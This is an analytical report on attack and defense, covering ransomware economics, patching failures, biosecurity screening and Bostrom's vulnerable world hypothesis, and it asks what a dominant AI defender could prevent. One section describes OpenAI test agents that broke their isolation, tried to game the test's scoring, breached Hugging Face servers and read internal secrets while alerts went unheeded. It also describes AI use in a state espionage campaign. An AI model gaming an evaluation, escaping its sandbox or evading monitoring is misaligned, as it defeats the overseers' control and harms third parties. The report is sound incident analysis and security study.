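Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) finds no such decline. It surveyed organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries that had been hit by ransomware. Of those whose data was encrypted, 48% paid the ransom, close to the average of the past four years. Victims who hire a specialist like Coveware may be better advised than most, so payment rates could be falling among its clients but not among victims in general.

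Ransomware gangs' total income has barely changed. Chainalysis expects its figure for 2025 to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, slightly above the total for 2024. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as more gangs went after larger organizations. Coveware reported a higher median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026, and an average of $1.88 million. The median had halved since the previous quarter while the average had nearly tripled, mainly because a group called Silent Ransom extracted large sums from law firms, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Initial demands can be higher. Sophos puts the median for British victims at $2.5 million.

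Ransom payments are also a poor measure of harm. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times as much as all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

### From locked files to stolen ones

Backups can greatly reduce the value of a decryption key. Suppose a factory loses $100,000 for every day it can't work. Without backups, it needs 30 days to rebuild its systems, or five days with the criminals' key. The key saves 25 days, so the factory should be willing to pay up to $2.5 million for it. If the factory can restore everything from backups in seven days, the key saves only two days and is worth at most $200,000. The factory still loses $700,000 while it restores its systems, but the criminals can extract much less from it.

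Criminals responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it. In the second quarter of 2026, 76% of Coveware's cases involved data theft. Theft is easier to hide than encryption, because copying files can look like normal network traffic, while encrypting them takes a lot of processing and may set off alarms. Backups don't help against theft, because the victim still has its files and fears what others will do with the copies.

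But stolen data is harder to sell back than a decryption key, because a victim can test a key at once but can't verify that data has been deleted. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data the gang had told paying victims it had deleted. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Klue reportedly paid, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and made its own demands. Veeam notes that even genuine proof of deletion would cover only one copy.

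This doubt lowers the most a victim should pay. The earlier threat game set the threatener's leverage at qD, which assumed that payment removes the danger. If the chance of harm is q after a refusal and q′ after a payment, the leverage is only

(q − q′) × D

For example, suppose publication of stolen data would cost a law firm $5 million, and the firm expects an 80% chance of publication if it refuses to pay and 50% if it pays. It should pay at most $1.5 million. If payment made no difference, it should pay nothing, although it would still lose $4 million on average. In Coveware's cases, 15% of victims who faced only data theft paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* for the earlier figure. So although data theft seems harder to prevent than file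 locking, the ransom demands that follow it seem easier to refuse.

The forty people with the pathogen would have the same problem. They could hand over every sample they admitted to having, but they could not prove that they had no others. A dominant defender that doubted them would have less reason to give up the province, even if its filters were poor. But its doubt would not protect the people who might be infected.

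Most stolen business records couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a threat to publish a pathogen's design would be far more serious, because anyone could then try to build the pathogen. The same applies to a copy of the defender's own software, and later spending on defense can't retrieve a copy that has left the network.

### Why fewer victims pay

Better recovery is only one possible reason payment rates are falling. Chainalysis credits companies' improved response to incidents, closer attention from regulators, and police action against several large gangs. Coveware credits the combined work of defenders, police and lawyers.

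The American figures suggest that policing mattered. US authorities disrupted the ALPHV/BlackCat gang in December 2023, and British and American authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Total payments fell by a third in 2024, while reported incidents fell by only 2%, so the average payment per incident dropped from about $730,000 to about $500,000. From 2022 to 2024, ALPHV/BlackCat took about $1.1 million per incident, compared with about $320,000 for Akira, the gang with the most incidents. Removing a gang like ALPHV/BlackCat can therefore lower the average even if victims' defenses don't improve.

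FinCEN can't measure how much difference better backups made, because victims who refuse to pay rarely appear in its data. The causes also overlap. The police operation against LockBit disrupted a major gang and produced evidence that criminals keep data after payment, which gave later victims a reason to refuse. According to Chainalysis, the criminals who remained after such operations scattered into smaller groups, many of which use badly made software that lets victims decrypt their files without paying.

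Legal bans probably account for only a small part of the fall in payment rates so far. North Carolina and Florida forbid public agencies from paying ransoms, but most victims are private companies elsewhere. To isolate the effect of backups, researchers would have to compare victims with and without usable backups who were attacked by the same gang at about the same time. Without such a comparison, falling payment rates are only weak evidence that denial works.

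### Slow repairs and cheap attacks

The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so many victims could have prevented it by installing the patch. The attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

In 2017, attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. A patch for the flaw they used came out in March, and Equifax's staff began installing it at once but missed one old application. The attack started in May, and nobody noticed until the end of July. Years before, an audit had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax installed patches and recommended keeping an accurate list of its equipment, but Equifax did not carry out the recommendations in time.

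*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that poorly defended organizations have survived mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Most of these organizations escape serious harm because criminals lack the time to attack them, so they see little reason to spend more on security.

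AI could remove this protection by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a small clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack on it has a 10% chance of success. The attack would earn $2,000 on average, so a criminal wouldn't spend $5,000 on skilled labor for it. The same attack would be very profitable if it cost $168, the price of a run in AISI's hardest test. AI could also let people without technical training attempt attacks, and it could remove the habits and reused tools that help investigators recognize an attacker.

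AI may also shorten the time defenders have to install a patch, because attackers can work out from a published patch what the flaw was. About a month passed between the patch for the flaw WannaCry used and the first public code that exploited it. If AI had cut that month to a day, an organization that took three weeks to install the patch would have been exposed for nearly all of those three weeks.

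*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that criminals' reluctance to provoke governments may not limit the damage as attacks get cheaper, because restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows and because attackers can't predict the damage they will cause. In 2021, the alleged attackers of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, said they hadn't meant to cause widespread disruption.

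The evidence since then is mixed so far on whether AI has made small, neglected organizations worth attacking. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and the average price of access to a hacked organization fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, although much of the access for sale at that price is of limited use. Sophos finds that small organizations stop fewer attacks. But the median victim size in Coveware's cases rose to 750 employees in 2026, and Chainalysis also saw gangs turn to larger targets.

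Unpatched flaws have also become a less common way in. In Sophos' survey they were the root cause of 18% of incidents, down from 32% a year earlier, while malicious email and phishing together caused half. Faster patching would not have stopped the Silent Ransom members who walked into law offices, pretended to be computer support staff and copied files.

Some AI developers try to help defenders by giving them strong models early. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Programs like this speed up discovery, but a known flaw still has to be patched, and Equifax already knew about its flaw. Suppose a program finds 1,000 flaws, software makers write patches for 600, and customers install 300 of the patches before attackers catch up. Attackers can still use the other 700 flaws. The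 program may also have made 300 of those easier to find, because the patches that customers haven't installed show attackers where to look.

### Attacks by AI agents

Attackers have begun to hand most of the work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in only for a few important decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, which would have slowed the group down.

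Anthropic discovered the campaign and closed the accounts because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have noticed the campaign.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and about 700 took part in the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI later found that many already had what they needed for a passing score.

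The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system without realizing what the messages meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. The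 agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of the repair.

Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, noticed the attack first. On July 16, without knowing who was responsible, it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and its investigators connected it to the Hugging Face attack a day later. METR didn't examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent its own failures.

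Many of OpenAI's best defenses were switched off, so the breach does not show that they failed. The tests ran without the safeguards that protect customers and the systems that monitor the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for, and the June 27 alert shows that a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

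A dominant defender that tested its own defenses might face the same danger, because the agents running the tests would need to be good at attacking. OpenAI's agents were doing this kind of work when they escaped.

### What a single owner could fix

Many of the weaknesses of today's networks come from divided ownership. Microsoft wrote a patch that would have stopped WannaCry, but it couldn't make hospitals and companies install it. A business that neglects security saves money, while much of the damage from a breach falls on its customers. Coveware points out that when criminals break in through a supplier, the records that would reveal the intrusion may belong to somebody else. A dominant defender that owned all the machines could find a flaw, write the patch, install it everywhere and search every network for signs of the same attacker.

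Rapid updates also carry risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A defender that could change every machine within an hour could break them all just as quickly, and so could an intruder who gained control of its update system. The defender could reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and by running different software in different places, but with either precaution it would lose some of the advantage of being a single owner.

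Old equipment would remain vulnerable for a while, because a hospital scanner or a power station's controls may run software that nobody can update, and replacing them takes factories and installers. A wealthy defender could eventually replace such equipment, or disconnect what it couldn't replace. If it let people own computers it didn't control, those would go unpatched as they do now.

Common ownership doesn't guarantee that information reaches the people who need it. Equifax put security and operations under different executives, whose staff communicated badly. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board, and another team repaired the system without knowing about it. A dominant defender made up of many people or AI agents could fail in the same way, although an AI system might share its records internally much better than a company does.

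Attackers would keep using deception and bribery as long as people could grant access. In 2025 a member of the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access to the broadcaster's network. The defender could take away people's power to grant access and have AI systems check every request. That would stop a caller impersonating an executive from persuading a tired help desk worker to reset a password. But people who lost their passwords would still need a way back into their accounts, and attackers would try to impersonate them.

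A lead over outside attackers would also give the defender no advantage over its own agents, which would have similar abilities and start inside its networks. The defender would have to keep its agents apart, watch them with systems they couldn't influence, and stop them quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert of the most severe kind, the company now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hundreds of agents working together could do a lot of damage in that time, so a defender running millions would probably need automatic shutdowns, which OpenAI says it is working toward.

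## Arguments and forecasts about a defender far more capable than its attackers

In today's networks and simulated attacks, defenders are at best slightly ahead of attackers. People therefore have to rely on argument to judge what difference a lead of decades would make, and they disagree about whether enough ability and money would make every attack fail.

### Checking a design and inventing one

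Snyder-Beattie, who drew up the four-part plan against pathogens, expects detection to favor the defender in the long run if someone puts resources into it. He argues that if AI becomes good enough to redesign a pathogen to evade screening, it should be just as good at screening, because verifying a result is generally easier than producing it.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. No computer can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Checking whether a DNA sequence would make a deadly virus is much harder. The screener has to predict what the sequence would do in a human body, while the designer already knows its purpose and may have tested it on animals.

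The designer may also be trying to fool the screener. Suppose a screening program misses one in 1,000 disguised versions of a dangerous sequence. A designer with a copy of the program can test versions privately until one passes, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Many of the disguised versions would no longer work as a weapon, and the designer would need a laboratory to find out which ones do. A designer without a copy has to place real orders. If every rejected order leads to an arrest, the chance of getting one through is about 0.1%. So the defender gains as much from keeping its program secret and investigating rejected orders as from the ease of checking. A dominant defender could also invent better disguises than its rivals and train the program on them first.

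Snyder-Beattie's argument works better for detecting outbreaks than for screening DNA orders, because a system that monitors outbreaks doesn't have to work out what an unfamiliar sequence does. If the sequence becomes twice as common in a city's sewage every few days, something is spreading. An attacker can disguise much about a pathogen but can't hide its growth from a defender that takes enough samples, although people are already infected by the time the defender detects that growth.

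Even if any single attack is easy to check, a defender that wants to ignore all threats has to know that no attack works. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of software flaw, but nobody has a comparable method for the human body.

### Wealth, coordination and foresight

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that defenses against a country with very powerful AI "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI". Without it, other countries couldn't match the leader's drones in number or quality, or outwit its cyberattacks. He compares such a contest to a war between humans and mice. Amodei fears a dictatorship with this kind of lead, but his argument applies equally to a dominant defender whose rivals have no comparable AI.

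Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably restrain the leader, which might locate and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. A dominant defender that could do all this could take away even a nuclear state's leverage. Amodei isn't sure that any of it is feasible. A state that saw its deterrent disappearing would also have reason to make its threats early.

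The comparison with mice also suggests a limit. Humans would win any war with mice, yet they haven't kept mice out of their kitchens, and some mice carry viruses that kill people. Superior ability lets a defender beat the attackers it can find, but small groups can avoid fighting in the open.

Amodei is more pessimistic about biology. A pathogen spreads on its own, while somebody has to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He thinks much of the damage would usually happen before the response took effect. But this is mostly a problem of organization, which a dominant defender should be best at. It could have factories waiting and robots ready to deliver the vaccine. If infections double every three days, as in Snyder-Beattie's calculation, there are about a thousandth as many cases to deal with when the response takes effect 30 days sooner.

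It couldn't remove every delay. A vaccinated person typically needs about two weeks to develop protection, and infections would multiply about 25-fold in that time at this rate. Filters that are already running avoid this delay because they don't depend on a response.

A dominant defender could also discover dangerous technologies before its rivals and prepare for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends a similar strategy for today's world, which he calls differential technological development. It involves slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that, if possible, the protection comes first. Bostrom (2019) points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that delaying a dangerous technology even briefly can help if it gives people time to prepare.

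Finding a weapon first doesn't guarantee that a defense exists, however, and the search can itself be dangerous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. A superintelligent defender would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it might also experiment with much stranger technologies.

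### Reasons some attacks might stay cheap

Breaking something usually takes less precision than keeping it working. A person dies if the heart, the lungs or the brain fails, so an attacker can choose which one to damage, while a doctor has to keep all three working. If this were true of attack and defense in general, defense might always take more resources than attack, however capable the defender is.

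But some kinds of protection need little precision either. A filter can stop thousands of different microbes even if nobody knows how they cause disease. The defender can also replace things that are easy to copy after an attacker destroys them. For example, a hospital can restore its records if it keeps copies in ten places. The argument is therefore strongest for things that nobody can replace, such as people and species, and an extortionist would threaten those if the defender cared about them.

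Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call the attacker's freedom to pick one weak point the "many-to-one" problem and say it has often given offense the advantage. They recommend several imperfect layers of defense, so that one layer stops what another misses. If five layers each independently stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 100,000 gets through.

Barten and Martin also describe how this could fail. If an attacker can take over the world by winning in a single domain, such as biology, then good defenses in every other domain are useless. They call this the "single domain theorem". It is almost true by definition, so it can't settle whether such a domain exists. They are also considering AI systems of roughly similar power on both sides. A dominant defender could build many layers of defense in every domain it knew about, so its main risk would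 be a domain it had overlooked.

Barten and Martin add that a defender may have to obey laws its attackers can ignore. They compare several roles that a defending AI could have:

- A security company could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere.
- A police force could act only within its territory and after somebody had broken a law.
- An army could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but normally not against its own citizens.
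- A security service could act in secret, though discovery might also lead to conflict.
- A sovereign could do whatever its constitution allowed.

An attacking AI could copy itself onto hacked computers and use stolen money to hire people. The defender would have other advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities.

A dominant defender would probably be a sovereign in this sense, and it might be able to change the law. Some changes would restrict freedom very little. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that US federal law doesn't require suppliers to screen orders. The forty people with the pathogen might therefore be able to buy much of what they need legally today. A screening requirement would change that without anyone having to search a home. But after making all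 the easy changes, even a far more capable defender would have to choose between tolerating some danger and treating innocent people as suspects. If it could change the law, a law against treating innocent people as suspects would in effect express one of its own values.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

These arguments all concern attacks people can already imagine. Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody discovered a far easier means of destruction. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball by luck.

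Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history in which an atomic bomb needs only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. To persuade other physicists not to publish, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he had kept quiet, others would have discovered it. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later, people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

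The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

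- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Easy nuclear bombs are only one kind of black ball. A technology could also give states a reason to strike first, encourage millions of people to do small amounts of harm that add up to a disaster, or have a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late. Of these, technologies that make destruction easy are the greatest threat to a dominant defender facing small groups.

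How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage it does. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to make one. If it is a small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years under the default condition.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

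The hypothesis could also be true without leaving a dominant defender vulnerable, because the devastation is likely only under the default condition. Bostrom notes that, as far as this danger is concerned, a superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else could provide the global authority that the default condition lacks. It would still need to stop individuals, and for this he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when somebody seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

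The Panopticon would protect the defender by stopping people before they finished the weapon, but it would not make the weapon less destructive. Attackers would therefore keep their leverage only if they could build a weapon unobserved and no affordable defense could limit the damage. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage even at "technological maturity", when people have nearly as much control over nature as is feasible, but he does not argue that it will.

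He argues that partial measures achieve surprisingly little. Halving the number of people willing to use a new weapon might reduce the risk from easy destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon will be. Suppose there are 100,000 willing attackers, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if more than 50,000 are needed, which has a probability of about 6%.

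The same reasoning applies to defenses that reduce the damage from each attack. In this example, halving the damage would again prevent devastation only about 6% of the time, but reducing it a thousandfold would do so 60% of the time. We could therefore learn little from a modest improvement in today's defenses about what a dominant defender could achieve with an enormous one.

### Replies to the hypothesis

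Some people see the absence of visiting aliens as indirect support for the hypothesis, because it would make sense if civilizations usually destroyed themselves. Nielsen (2023), an essay on Bostrom's paper, begins with a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan calls despair over that prospect "quite premature". The absence of aliens is very weak evidence for a black ball, since humans might also be one of the first technical civilizations.

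A more practical reply is that the urn metaphor makes invention look too random. In its simplest version, the color of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom accepts that real technologies depend on one another and often show signs of danger in advance, which is why he thinks developing protective technologies first can help. This reply is especially strong for a dominant defender, which could foresee more than anyone else, though it could still miss a dangerous technology.

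Tabarrok's argument that defenders adapt to new weapons also counts against the hypothesis, but a black ball might leave nobody to adapt.

The most serious objection to Bostrom's remedy is that it could be as bad as the danger. He acknowledges that total surveillance could protect a tyrant from rebellion and make everyone else afraid to be different. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if people with terrible aims captured it, there might be no other country left to show that a better life was possible. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the surveillance system, and limiting what the system releases to the information needed for a particular purpose. He leaves open whether these safeguards would work.

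A defender that starts building a surveillance system only after somebody discovers a catastrophic weapon may be too late. Bostrom imagines that a scientist publishes a harmless-looking result and a blogger explains a week later how to kill millions with it. The defender might then have only days, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. It could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but then anybody who seized control could switch it on.

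### The period of building defenses

Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and closing when people can afford to keep the damage acceptably low. A dominant defender could therefore be very safe in the long run but still face years of extortion before then.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) applies this idea to pathogens. It argues that nobody in 2026 has the knowledge to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that people would probably acquire it within a century even without AI. If AI fits a century of research into ten years, people could have that knowledge by 2036. Teaching AI models to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't prevent this, because ordinary biological research would supply the knowledge anyway. The risk would fall only once a superintelligence was powerful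 enough to end the danger.

Amodei gives another reason to expect the risk to rise. Somebody with the skill to make a plague today has probably trained for years and has a career to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and patience. AI could give them the skill. He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The central estimate in the Cambridge laboratory trial was smaller, but very imprecise. Amodei doesn't expect attacks as soon as they become possible, and he admits that violent people may find pathogens unappealing, but he considers this flimsy protection.

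A simple example shows how the risk can rise and then fall. Suppose ten more groups learn to make a deadly pathogen each year, and each capable group has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of releasing it. The defender installs air-cleaning equipment at a steady pace and reaches every building in ten years. Assume, crudely, that the chance of a release succeeding equals the share of buildings still unprotected.

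At the start no group can make the pathogen, so there is no risk. After five years, 50 groups can make it and half the buildings are unprotected, so the risk is 2.5% a year. After ten years, 100 groups can make it, but a release would achieve nothing. The table shows how the total risk depends on how fast each side moves.

| Groups that learn to make the pathogen each year | Years needed to protect every building | Average number of successful attacks before the work is finished |
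|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.04 |

If AI doubles how fast knowledge spreads but doesn't speed up construction, the total risk doubles. If AI also doubles the speed of construction, the total risk falls to half its original level, because the dangerous period is shorter. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up manufacturing and installation as much as research. In the near term it probably won't, since AI can already do research on a computer but can't yet install filters. A dominant defender with plenty of robots might speed up construction more than research.

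*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* calls the offense-defense balance irrelevant to its argument, because the ability to make a pathogen that could cause extinction would rise from zero whatever the balance was. The ability would rise, but the risk also depends on what happens after a release. If every building had clean air before anyone could make the pathogen, the ability could grow without much increase in risk. One reader objected that AI could speed up the management of biological research as well as the research itself, and another suggested directing AI toward monitoring and defense.

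According to the post, the dangerous period is shortest if superintelligence arrives very soon after AI that can speed up biology, but this also leaves little time to make sure that the superintelligence has acceptable goals. People could then escape extortion by small groups only to live under a dominant AI that didn't care about them.

Further research could also open new vulnerabilities after the period ends. If a new one appeared every ten years and took a year to close, the defender would be exposed a tenth of the time. It could reduce this exposure by controlling research or by searching for vulnerabilities further ahead. At technological maturity, little would be left to discover, and the balance might settle in favor of either offense or defense.

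### Who expects what

Shulman was the most optimistic about biology, suggesting in 2020 that defenses could keep the risk close to zero indefinitely. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, but that until then the main protection would have to be stopping people from making the weapons. He was more optimistic about cyberattacks, where he saw "at least some hope" that defense could keep up. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* acknowledges that a superintelligence could remove the danger, but predicts that it would do so by taking control of the world.

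In July 2025, Barten and Martin rated the present balance in several domains and asked what might change it.

| Domain | Present balance | What AI might add to defense | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Rapid detection, vaccines that spread from person to person | Whether detection is faster than the creation of new pathogens |
| Cyberattacks | Moderately favors offense | Formal verification, automatic patching | Whether verification works for large systems |
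| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Tools that verify content and detect manipulation | Whether truth tends to win |
| Physical attacks | Depends on the context | Surveillance, fast response, stronger infrastructure | Whether somebody invents new weapons |

They call these ratings speculative and wrote parts of the post with AI. Like Amodei, they rank biology as harder to defend than computer networks, but both judgments are about a world with many competing actors. Barten and Martin concluded that the balance remains uncertain, and Barten later told a reader that people should prepare for either side to have the advantage.

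That reader, Seth Herd, thought the defenses Barten and Martin discussed might work for months or years against AI of roughly human ability, but not against a superintelligence that could invent new strategies. If the superintelligence is the defender, his reasoning favors defense, because the attackers have to find something it hasn't thought of.

None of these writers estimates how often a superintelligent defender would succeed. Amodei's doubling or tripling describes how much existing models might help an attacker. Bostrom's 5 or 10% is a rough guess about the effect of fewer people wanting to cause destruction. The estimate by Snyder-Beattie's team is for a plan that today's governments and factories would have to carry out. A forecast for a dominant defender would also need to specify whether the defender had already built its defenses.
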